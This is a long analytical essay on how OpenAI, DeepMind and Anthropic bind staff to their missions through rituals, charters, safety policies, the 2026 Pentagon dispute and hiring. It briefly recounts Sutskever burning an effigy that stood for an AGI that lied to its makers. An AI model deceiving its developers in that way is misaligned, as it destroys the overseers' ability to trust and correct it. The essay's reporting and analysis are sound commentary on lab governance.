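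An AI lab is a secular organisation, but its purpose is unusually hard to test because nobody can yet check whether AGI will benefit humanity. On Rappaport's account, a lab's rituals might therefore bind its staff better than an ordinary company's would. But the labs ask very little of staff at these occasions, since joining in a chant requires no sacrifice and listening to a talk takes an hour of paid time.

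Rituals that take little effort are easy to fake. Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992) describes the year he spent inside an American technology company, which he called "Tech", where managers used speeches, workshops and slogans to try to make engineers identify with the firm. Many employees learned to show enthusiasm at the right moments and to mock it at others, and some were no longer sure which reaction was their own. They kept working very hard despite the mockery, and being able to joke about the culture made it seem more open than it was. An outsider therefore can't learn much about whether employees believe in their company's mission from hearing them laugh about its rituals.

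### OpenAI's chant and effigy

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave impassioned speeches from early on. Joshua Achiam, who joined in 2017 and is now the company's chief futurist, described them in court in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit. He said they were usually about the approaching future, which sounded like science fiction, according to The Verge's *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches*.

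Sutskever's favourite phrase was "Feel the AGI". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he had led employees in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party, and that staff liked it enough to make it a reaction emoji in Slack. MIT Technology Review also reports chants at team meetings, and compares talk of AGI to waiting for the Second Coming.

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes an offsite for senior staff in September 2022 at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist. Before setting it on fire, he told his colleagues that it stood for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good, but then discovered was lying to them. He said OpenAI's duty was to destroy it.

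Burning the effigy was an excellent way to create common knowledge, since nobody there could have missed it or doubted that the others had seen it. It was weak as a costly signal, because burning a piece of wood is much easier than destroying a working system worth billions of dollars. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse distinguishes rare, intense rituals, which bind small groups through vivid memories, from frequent, calm ones, which can spread a doctrine through a large community. The burning was a rare, intense ritual. It may have meant a great deal to the people around the fire, but it could do little for the hundreds who joined OpenAI after ChatGPT came out two months later.

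Not everyone at OpenAI shared Sutskever's expectations. *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* (Al-Sibai), also drawing on Hao's reporting, describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". A researcher interrupted to ask which bunker. Sutskever replied that they would definitely build one before releasing AGI, and that going into it would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) explains that he thought the scientists would need protection because governments would want the technology so badly. The researcher later told Hao that Sutskever belonged to "a group of people", presumably not including the researcher, who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture".

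The unity expressed in the chant faced its hardest test in November 2023, when Sutskever helped to dismiss Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Many of them must have chanted with Sutskever less than a year earlier. The chant had made it common knowledge that they were all excited about AGI, but not who should control it or what would count as building it too fast. People can often agree on a slogan for a long time without noticing that they disagree about what follows from it. Fortune (2024) describes the revolt as the work of an organisation "marching in lockstep" around a common mission, but reports that this unity seemed long gone by the following May.

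### DeepMind's public tests

DeepMind's best-known shared occasions were contests that its programs might have lost. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, and won four. The lab streamed the games live, and a documentary film followed the team. DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a similar way at CASP, a competition in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the organisers reveal the measured answers.

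The match created the kind of common knowledge that interested Chwe, because every employee knew that every colleague had seen the result, along with millions of strangers. It was also harder to fake than a chant. But it showed only that the lab's methods worked, which supports the claim that DeepMind could build AGI, not that it would do so carefully. Cheering the result didn't reveal a researcher's motives either, since someone who had joined to benefit humanity would have cheered as loudly as someone who just wanted to beat a world champion.

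This practice suits the lab's academic manner. Colleagues can accept a result published in *Nature* whatever they think of the mission. The practice also doesn't rely on one speaker, since any team can produce the next result. But it requires the lab to keep winning, and in November 2022 ChatGPT, from its rival OpenAI, was the most discussed result in the field.

Public contests reveal little about what Hassabis tells his staff in private or what they say about it afterwards. DeepMind may have had its own chants and nicknames, but its internal rituals are unknown.

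### Anthropic's fortnightly talks

Every two weeks, Amodei gives an hour-long company-wide talk at Anthropic, a routine he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He brings a three- or four-page document, covers three or four topics, such as new models, the rest of the industry or geopolitics, and then takes questions. A large part of the company attends, in person or by video. Staff call the talk a Dario Vision Quest, a name that stuck even though Amodei tried to fight it because it made it sound as if he were "going off and smoking peyote".

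Between talks, Dario Amodei writes long messages in a Slack channel, often in reply to worries that staff have raised in internal surveys. He says he avoids "corpo speak" and tells employees plainly what is going wrong. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares this candor to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater, and notes that critics worry such bluntness can make employees more guarded.

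Amodei told Patel that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on making sure the culture is good. In a 60-hour week that would be 20 to 24 hours, nearly all of it outside the talk, which takes only one hour every other week. Nobody outside can check the estimate, and much of what he counts as culture, such as explaining strategy, is work that any chief executive does. Still, even a third would be a lot of his scarcest resource, and a stronger show of commitment than anything his audience has to do at the talks.

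He also told Patel that the effort is meant to make people feel the mission and to create a company where "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". This is very close to Chwe's idea, since it concerns what employees believe about each other as well as about AI. But by August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a person familiar with the matter was saying that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If his doubts are justified, the talks may be giving long-standing staff more faith in their colleagues than they should have.

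Amodei has also acted on the mission at the company's expense. The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic built filters in 2025 to catch conversations about biological weapons. They were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations, and the finance team complained that they were reducing profit margins. Amodei insisted on keeping them. The story comes from one anonymous person, but it describes a decision that changed what the company did, and according to Henrich's theory that sort of act should persuade followers.

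Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role from late 2022. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he describes how norms about the mission affected everyday life when about forty people worked in the office. Managers once surprised staff with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that this had made him uncomfortable, because they were not there to get rich, and that he would rather have had rice and beans. At lunch one day, someone said they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the subject changed. Nobody punished the teammate, but everyone at the table could tell that worry about AI was the expected answer.

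### The charge of cultishness

Outsiders often call this a cult. The Information's "The Cult of Anthropic" reports that some researchers find the staff "cultish", and a major investor told the publication that Amodei was more of a religious leader than a chief executive. The Washington Post published an account in November 2026 based on interviews with more than a dozen people. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), staff call themselves "Ants", and Amodei's writings and talks have made certain beliefs seem obvious inside the company, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development and that Claude might be conscious. One hiring manager joked in a text message that the company's culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult"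 interview.

Some of the people who call Anthropic a cult have quarrels with the company. Peter Thiel asked on a podcast whether any cult had ever founded such a successful company. He co-founded Palantir, whose chief executive is one of Amodei's critics. Investors who complain that Amodei ignores them are partly objecting that he puts something ahead of their returns, as a believer would. d'Ancona (2026) has no such stake and makes the harshest version of the accusation in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, that the staff's faith in their own virtue makes them reckless.

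The defence against the charge is that people at Anthropic can argue with its leaders. A person close to Amodei told The Information that anyone there can argue with him on Slack and that he will reply "in good faith as a peer". Vendrov, who was unhappy at the company, also remembers the leaders as very responsive to criticism. Not all of the Post's interviewees agreed with the charge. According to the summary of their interviews in Radio Santa Fe's *Las visiones apocalípticas sobre la IA de Darío Amodei, director de Anthropic* (2026), several former employees compared the atmosphere to that of a large scientific project.

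This answers the claim that nobody may disagree, but not the more serious worry about what the arguments can change. Amodei told Patel that everyone is "on the same page about the mission" and debates how best to accomplish it. A company can be very open about methods while treating as settled the question of whether it should build these systems at all. Vendrov had doubts of this kind. He felt the company was not doing what mattered, but found that he could not win any of the arguments and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better ones. His colleagues may have been right, but a junior employee will usually lose an argument with brilliant people who have rehearsed their case for years, even when the employee is right.

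An employee who left in 2026 described to the Post a way of thinking in which, because Anthropic acts responsibly, "it's responsible to acquire more power". If most staff think this way, the all-hands talks could spread a rationalisation as efficiently as they spread principles.

The frankness also depends on secrecy. In 2025 Amodei admitted to staff on Slack that taking money from the Middle East would probably enrich dictators, and Wired published the message. Radio Santa Fe, again summarising the Post, reports that Anthropic opened an internal investigation and, according to a former employee, dismissed the person responsible. Any company might do the same, but outsiders cannot hold Amodei to what he tells his staff if they never learn of it.

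### Whether the practices outlast the person

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The slogan was still in use outside the company in February 2026, when The Atlantic ran an article headlined *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026). The well-known accounts of the chant and the effigy all have Sutskever leading them, and none names anyone who took over. It is reasonable to guess that the rituals ended because he left, but OpenAI's rapid growth or its recent leadership crisis could also have ended them.

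Anthropic's practices look similar at first. The Vision Quest is named after Amodei and presents his opinions, and he told Patel that it is up to the leaders, "but especially me", to explain what the company stands for. If he left, another executive could speak in the same hour, but staff would hear that executive's vision instead of his.

Other parts of the culture depend less on him. Daniela Amodei runs the company from day to day. According to Meyer, in *Mission as Management*, many employees keep their own Slack notebooks, where they post hopes, fears and stray observations, and they could continue under any chief executive. New recruits will still be able to read his essays. The talks are also frequent and calm, like the rituals Whitehouse associates with doctrines that spread through large communities, so staff may have absorbed the ideas well enough to repeat them without him.

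Amodei also has more power than Sutskever had. OpenAI's staff could chant with their chief scientist and then follow their chief executive when the two disagreed. At Anthropic the same man explains the mission to staff and runs the company, so his departure would be a bigger loss. There is also a risk if he stays, because if he changed his mind about what the mission required, he could explain his new position to everyone within two weeks, and the employees most devoted to the mission are used to hearing from him what it means. The only good test would be an occasion when many of them thought he was wrong about the mission and acted on it.

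## Charters, pledges and safety policies

An Anthropic employee who thinks Amodei is wrong about what the mission requires can tell him so on Slack, but it is her reading of the mission against his. She would have a stronger case if the company had written down what it would do in certain circumstances and she could show that those circumstances had arrived. All three labs have made promises about their mission, but few of them would help an employee make such a case.

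Staff can hold managers to a promise only if it specifies a recognisable event and an action that must follow. A sentence about benefiting humanity specifies neither, so a manager can agree with every word of it and change nothing. It also matters who can edit the text. A lab that finds a promise burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it, so if rewriting is easy, the promise won't last long, however embarrassing it would be to break. Nobody knows whether a lab would keep a promise until keeping it has meant giving something up.

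| Document | Main promise | Trigger | Who can change it | Known cost to the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's sale terms, 2014 | No military use of DeepMind's technology | Any such use | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's launch announcement, 2015 | Research for everyone's benefit, free of financial pressure | None | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful rival and help it | The rival is close to AGI | OpenAI, by no stated procedure | None |
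| Google's AI Principles, 2018 to 2025 | No AI for weapons | A proposed weapons project | Google's management | A bid for a $10 billion contract |
| Anthropic's *Core Views*, 2023 | Sound the alarm if AI can't be made safe | Evidence of this, of no stated kind | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's core values, 2023 | Ignore whatever doesn't help to build AGI | None | OpenAI's management | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | A model reaches a dangerous capability | Anthropic's board | Expensive filters |
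| Responsible Scaling Policy, since February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | A clear lead, or careful rivals | Anthropic's board | None under these clauses |

### OpenAI's Charter

In the December 2015 blog post announcing OpenAI, the founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. This did not commit anyone to publishing, and Sutskever's email three weeks later shows that he already expected the company to become less open. OpenAI was at least honest about this in its 2018 Charter, where it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, so anyone who joined later had fair notice.

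The clause on helping a rival is the only part of the Charter with a specific trigger. OpenAI's example of when it would stop competing was if the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is unusually precise for a mission document, but OpenAI kept discretion over when to act. It wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" this one, left the details to case-by-case agreements, and gave nobody outside the company a say in whether a rival was close enough or careful enough. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such help, but its founders left OpenAI because they distrusted the people who would have to declare it trustworthy. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models, which OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent.

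OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. It came closest to joining one in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, though they did not publicly invoke the clause. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This work may well be useful, but all three companies kept competing.

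OpenAI once treated the clause as an important safeguard. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause alongside a cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman's principles of April 2026 leave out the clause, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This might be worth more than the clause, since it is easier to imagine several labs stopping together than one giving up. But he names no event that would begin such a period. He also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but doesn't explain in the document whether the clause still applies.

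The company's list of core values is even harder to use against the company. In October 2023 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had replaced the list on its careers page, which had included "thoughtful" and "unpretentious", with a new one that began with "AGI focus". Under the new list, anything that didn't help build safe and beneficial AGI was "out of scope". An employee might quote this against the advertisements that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026. But AGI is so expensive to build that any profitable product helps pay for it, so her manager could answer that advertising was within scope. OpenAI has found it easier to hold its staff to such texts, and has also judged them by the Charter.

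American nonprofits also have to describe their mission on their annual tax returns, and the tax authority can consider the description when it reviews their exemption. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) emphasises the removal of the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI replaced a much longer text with its usual one-sentence mission in its 2024 return. The removal is less suspicious than it looks, because OpenAI had used the same sentence in its Charter since 2018 and mentioned safety in the sentence after it. Dropping the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was the bigger loss, because it was the only part of the text that an outsider could have checked against the company's behaviour.

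### Anthropic's promise to pause

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement of strategy, Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" if it turned out that no available method could make advanced AI safe, so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous systems. It added that it should act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the optimists. But it didn't describe what would count as evidence either way, so an employee who found an experiment alarming would have to rely on her own judgement.

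Some people believed that Anthropic had also promised not to advance the state of the art. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got that impression from talking to Amodei. Anthropic never published such a promise, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models. One critic raised this with Anthropic employees and describes their answers in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On more than a dozen occasions, the critic writes, employees said that the Responsible Scaling Policy was the company's explicit commitment and people should hold Anthropic to that instead.

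They had good reason to trust the policy, because it was much more specific than anything else the labs had published. Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, was a set of conditional commitments. If tests suggested that a model could help people to make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as a list of capability levels, each with the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic accepted that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind. An engineer could cite this in a meeting to argue that training had to stop if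 the test results were in and the safeguards weren't ready, even if the sales team had made promises to customers.

The policy also cost money. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company developed its classifiers, which detect and block dangerous conversations, to comply with the stricter standard it put into force in May 2025. These appear to be the filters that Amodei insisted on keeping, and having a published requirement must have made it easier to refuse the finance team.

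When Anthropic fell short of its rules, it tended to report this scrupulously and then loosen the rules. In 2024 it admitted in its online revision log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and the main danger at that level came from users rather than thieves. But an employee who had been relying on the old wording would have found that it had changed shortly before the standard was first needed.

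In February 2026 Anthropic changed the central commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy no longer required it to pause on its own. The company gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
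- Governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became really dangerous, it would be coordinating with them.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

A collective action problem lies behind these, and Anthropic describes it in the current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company was blunter and cited "heightened competition".

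This is a good argument, but it was just as good in 2023. The founders' case for starting Anthropic already implied that a pause by one lab might achieve little. They promised one anyway, apparently because they expected governments to step in before it mattered. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it would stop while reckless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to decide whether to keep it.

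Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any lab's safety promises as worthless. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The policy's wording seems to support this defence. But Anthropic employees had told a critic that the policy was binding, and they presumably meant it. If so, some staff trusted the policy more than its text justified and had been using it to reassure others.

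The new version promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case and the one where staff would most want a commitment they could quote. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

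The other two labs had left themselves similar flexibility. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. Anthropic had promised more than either lab, so it had more commitments to give up.

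Anthropic can change its safety policy fairly easily. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board's members. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to ask the staff or give them notice. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

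Staff have some protection. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company must investigate, and the board gets a summary every quarter. But they can report only breaches of what the policy now requires, which is less than it used to require. They may also know less than before. Since July, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance, who now get a lightly redacted version. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's headcount at about 5,300, so 200 is less than 4% of staff.

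Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was poor. The old promise is not known to have caused a pause in the two and a half years it was in force.

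Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although commentators had worried that public investors would punish this sort of caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, for instance, imagined analysts calling the company slow and too safe. The delay doesn't seem to have put investors off, though they may change their minds if OpenAI releases something better in the meantime.

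A lab can evidently act on its mission without a written rule requiring it to. But this pause depended on Amodei's judgement, and staff who think it should last ten weeks have no clause to cite. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He hopes to formalise such steps over time. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

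### DeepMind's terms and Google's principles

DeepMind's founders obtained the earliest and most absolute of these promises. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it reportedly agreed to bar any military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology and to set up an ethics board. The founders have described the military condition in interviews, but neither side has published the contract. Staff therefore can't quote its terms, and outsiders don't know how long it was supposed to last or who could waive it.

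In June 2018, Google published a set of AI Principles after employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That summer, DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

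In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the Principles. It also admitted it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Google might well have lost the competition anyway, so the expected cost of withdrawing was its chance of winning multiplied by the profit, which is much less than $10 billion.

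The list of forbidden applications gave staff specific grounds for objecting to a project, which the phrase "to benefit humanity" never could. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees cited the Principles in a letter against Google's military contracts. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, defended the new version in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. Google now promises, roughly, to go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under this wording, an employee who objects to a weapons project has to persuade the people who want the contract that its benefits don't substantially outweigh its risks.

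In 2014, Hassabis made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Eleven years later, he publicly explained why Google didn't need such a ban, and he didn't mention whether the sale terms were still in force. His case isn't absurd. Amodei holds much the same view of democracies and AI, and few people in 2014 expected an army to be interested in a language model.

### The Pentagon's demand

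The Pentagon put all three labs to nearly the same test within a few months. In the summer of 2025 it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department that its AI contracts must allow any lawful use of the systems.

OpenAI had few commitments left that restricted military work, and Google had removed its list of prohibited AI uses a year earlier. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a narrower ban on developing weapons. Its Charter committed it to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", which people on both sides of an argument about national defence could cite.

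Anthropic had never opposed military work, and its models were running on the Pentagon's classified networks before its competitors' were. But it insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei objected to the surveillance on principle, because the government can legally buy data on people's movements and browsing, and AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to the weapons was narrower, that current models weren't reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary and offered to help improve them.

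The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either thing, that the law already restricted both, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. The last point has some force, because voters can't remove Amodei, and it is a problem for a country if its army needs a software company's permission. But the Pentagon fought very hard to avoid agreeing not to do either thing, when agreeing would have lost it little if it had no intention of doing them.

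On Tuesday 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday afternoon to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon might use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to cooperate, or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries. On Thursday Amodei published his refusal, writing that the company could not "in good conscience accede". The next day President Trump called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon applied the label, and government lawyers told a court in March that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security".

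OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that Friday night. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's two limits, and he presented the contract as including them. But it allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes and mostly tied the limits to existing laws and policies, which the government can change. After heavy criticism, he admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit wording against deliberate domestic surveillance. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a boycott campaign, QuitGPT, that attacked the company's ties to US politics. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* suggests that Altman wrote his April principles partly in answer to criticism of the Pentagon deal.

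Google attracted less attention. In April, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. According to the report, the contract included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Under those terms, employees can cite the statement to their managers, but even managers who agree with them have no power to stop the Pentagon.

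Anthropic lost government business. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), and Hegseth boasted that he had thrown Anthropic out of the building "forever". It is much less clear whether the company lost money overall. The contract was worth at most $200 million, under 1.5% of the roughly $14 billion a year that Anthropic was taking in by February. Within about four months, that figure had risen to $47 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Axios reports that the Claude app topped the American download charts after the dispute and doubts that the refusal reduced revenue at all. In August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

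Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, so its growth doesn't prove that refusing cost Anthropic nothing. More importantly, Anthropic's leaders should be judged on what they expected when they refused in February, not on what had happened by August. They had lost a customer, the president was attacking them by name, and every company that sold to the military had to wonder whether it could still use Claude. Anthropic's executives told the court in March that the label could cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. They had a reason to emphasise the damage, but the threat was real, and nobody could have counted on downloads to make up for it. This is the clearest case of any of the three labs accepting a large risk to its business rather than give up a stated limit.

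Anthropic refused the Pentagon in the same week that it retreated from its promise to pause. On Tuesday it published the new scaling policy, arguing that one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. The same argument could apply to its refusal on Thursday, since OpenAI took the work on Friday. Anthropic could answer that the two promises have different purposes. A pause is meant to reduce the danger to the world, so it fails if rivals cancel out the benefit, whereas a company can refuse to help surveil its fellow citizens simply because it doesn't want to take part.

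It was also much clearer that the moment had come. Anthropic found it hard to say whether its models had crossed the thresholds in its scaling policy, and it could always run another test. Hegseth, by contrast, had named the uses he wanted Anthropic to permit and set a deadline, so any employee who had heard the company describe its two limits would have known by Friday evening whether it had kept them.

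## Hiring for belief in the mission

Anthropic's staff could tell by Friday evening whether the company had kept its word to refuse certain military uses, but this would have mattered little if none of them cared. To get employees who care, a lab can hire people who already believe in the mission or persuade people after they join. Sociologists call these selection and socialisation. All-hands talks and chants are mostly socialisation. Selection needs a hiring filter, meaning any step in recruitment that selects people for their values or beliefs rather than their skill. A coding test doesn't count, but asking applicants why they want the job does if a bad answer can get them rejected.

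Two workforces could give the same answers to a survey about the mission, one because of selection and the other because of socialisation, but their beliefs would probably fail in different circumstances. Someone who worried about AI for years before she applied can use that worry to judge the lab, while someone who learned to worry from the chief executive's talks is more likely to change her mind when he changes his. But a lab can select only from the believers who apply, and there may be too few. A lab could find out how much selection and socialisation each contribute by surveying recruits on their first day and again a year later. None of the three labs is known to have published such a comparison.

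### Schneider's cycle

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model to explain how the people in an organisation become alike even if nobody plans it. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisation picks the applicants who resemble its existing staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Each round narrows the range of people further. The founders have an outsized influence because they choose the first employees, who attract and choose the next ones. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes Schneider's claim that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". On this view, everyone at a lab may believe in its mission because the lab attracted, hired and kept people who already did, without persuading anyone.

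The evidence for the model is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher tested the attraction stage by giving people job offers from two organisations and asking them to accept one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but not in any other need measured, which is only weak support for the model. Attraction may have a stronger effect at AI labs, since few employers publish long essays about the end of the world, and applicants who find such essays ridiculous can easily work elsewhere.

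### Committed start-ups

The best evidence on how founders' hiring choices affect young technology companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan began in 1994. They chose Silicon Valley firms with at least ten employees, most of them no more than ten years old. They asked a founder of each firm what model of organisation he or she had started with, and the current chief executive what the model was now. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to bind people to the firm, what it looked for when hiring, and how it made sure that people did the right thing. Just over half of the founders described one of five combinations.

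| Model | What binds people to the firm | What it hires for | How it controls work | Share of founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 31% |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 8% |
| Commitment | Love of the firm | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal rules | 5% |
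| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 3% |

The commitment model is the closest to hiring for belief. Founders who chose it wanted their companies to be something like a family. In the teaching slides for MIT Sloan's *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, one founder hopes that people "would only leave when they retire", and another fondly remembers Bill Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, flipping hamburgers at the company picnic.

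Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed 154 companies until June 2001. Twenty-eight failed, but none of the 11 with a commitment founder did. That could be luck, since 11 firms picked at random from this sample would all have survived about one time in ten. Commitment firms were also more than three times as likely as engineering firms to go public in any given period, which is harder to put down to luck. After they went public, their share prices grew no faster than those of other firms.

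About half of the firms had a chief executive whose model differed from the founder's, and these firms were roughly three times as likely to fail as those that kept the founder's model. Hiring an outside chief executive had no clear effect on failure if the model stayed the same. This suggests that a successor can keep a company stable by keeping the founder's model, which is encouraging for a lab whose culture seems to depend on one person.

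*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), an earlier paper from the project, examined who leaves when the model changes, using turnover figures from about 100 of the firms for 1991 to 1995. On average, 13% of employees left each year. In the paper's simplest statistical model, a firm that kept all three of its founder's choices would lose about 7% of its staff in a year, and a firm that changed all three would lose about 21%. (The paper puts the gap at only about four percentage points because it estimates the square root of turnover and then squares the difference, which understates the effect.) The extra departures seemed to come mostly from the longest-serving employees, whom the researchers call a disenchanted old guard. The researchers could not date the changes, so in some firms high turnover may have come first and prompted the new model.

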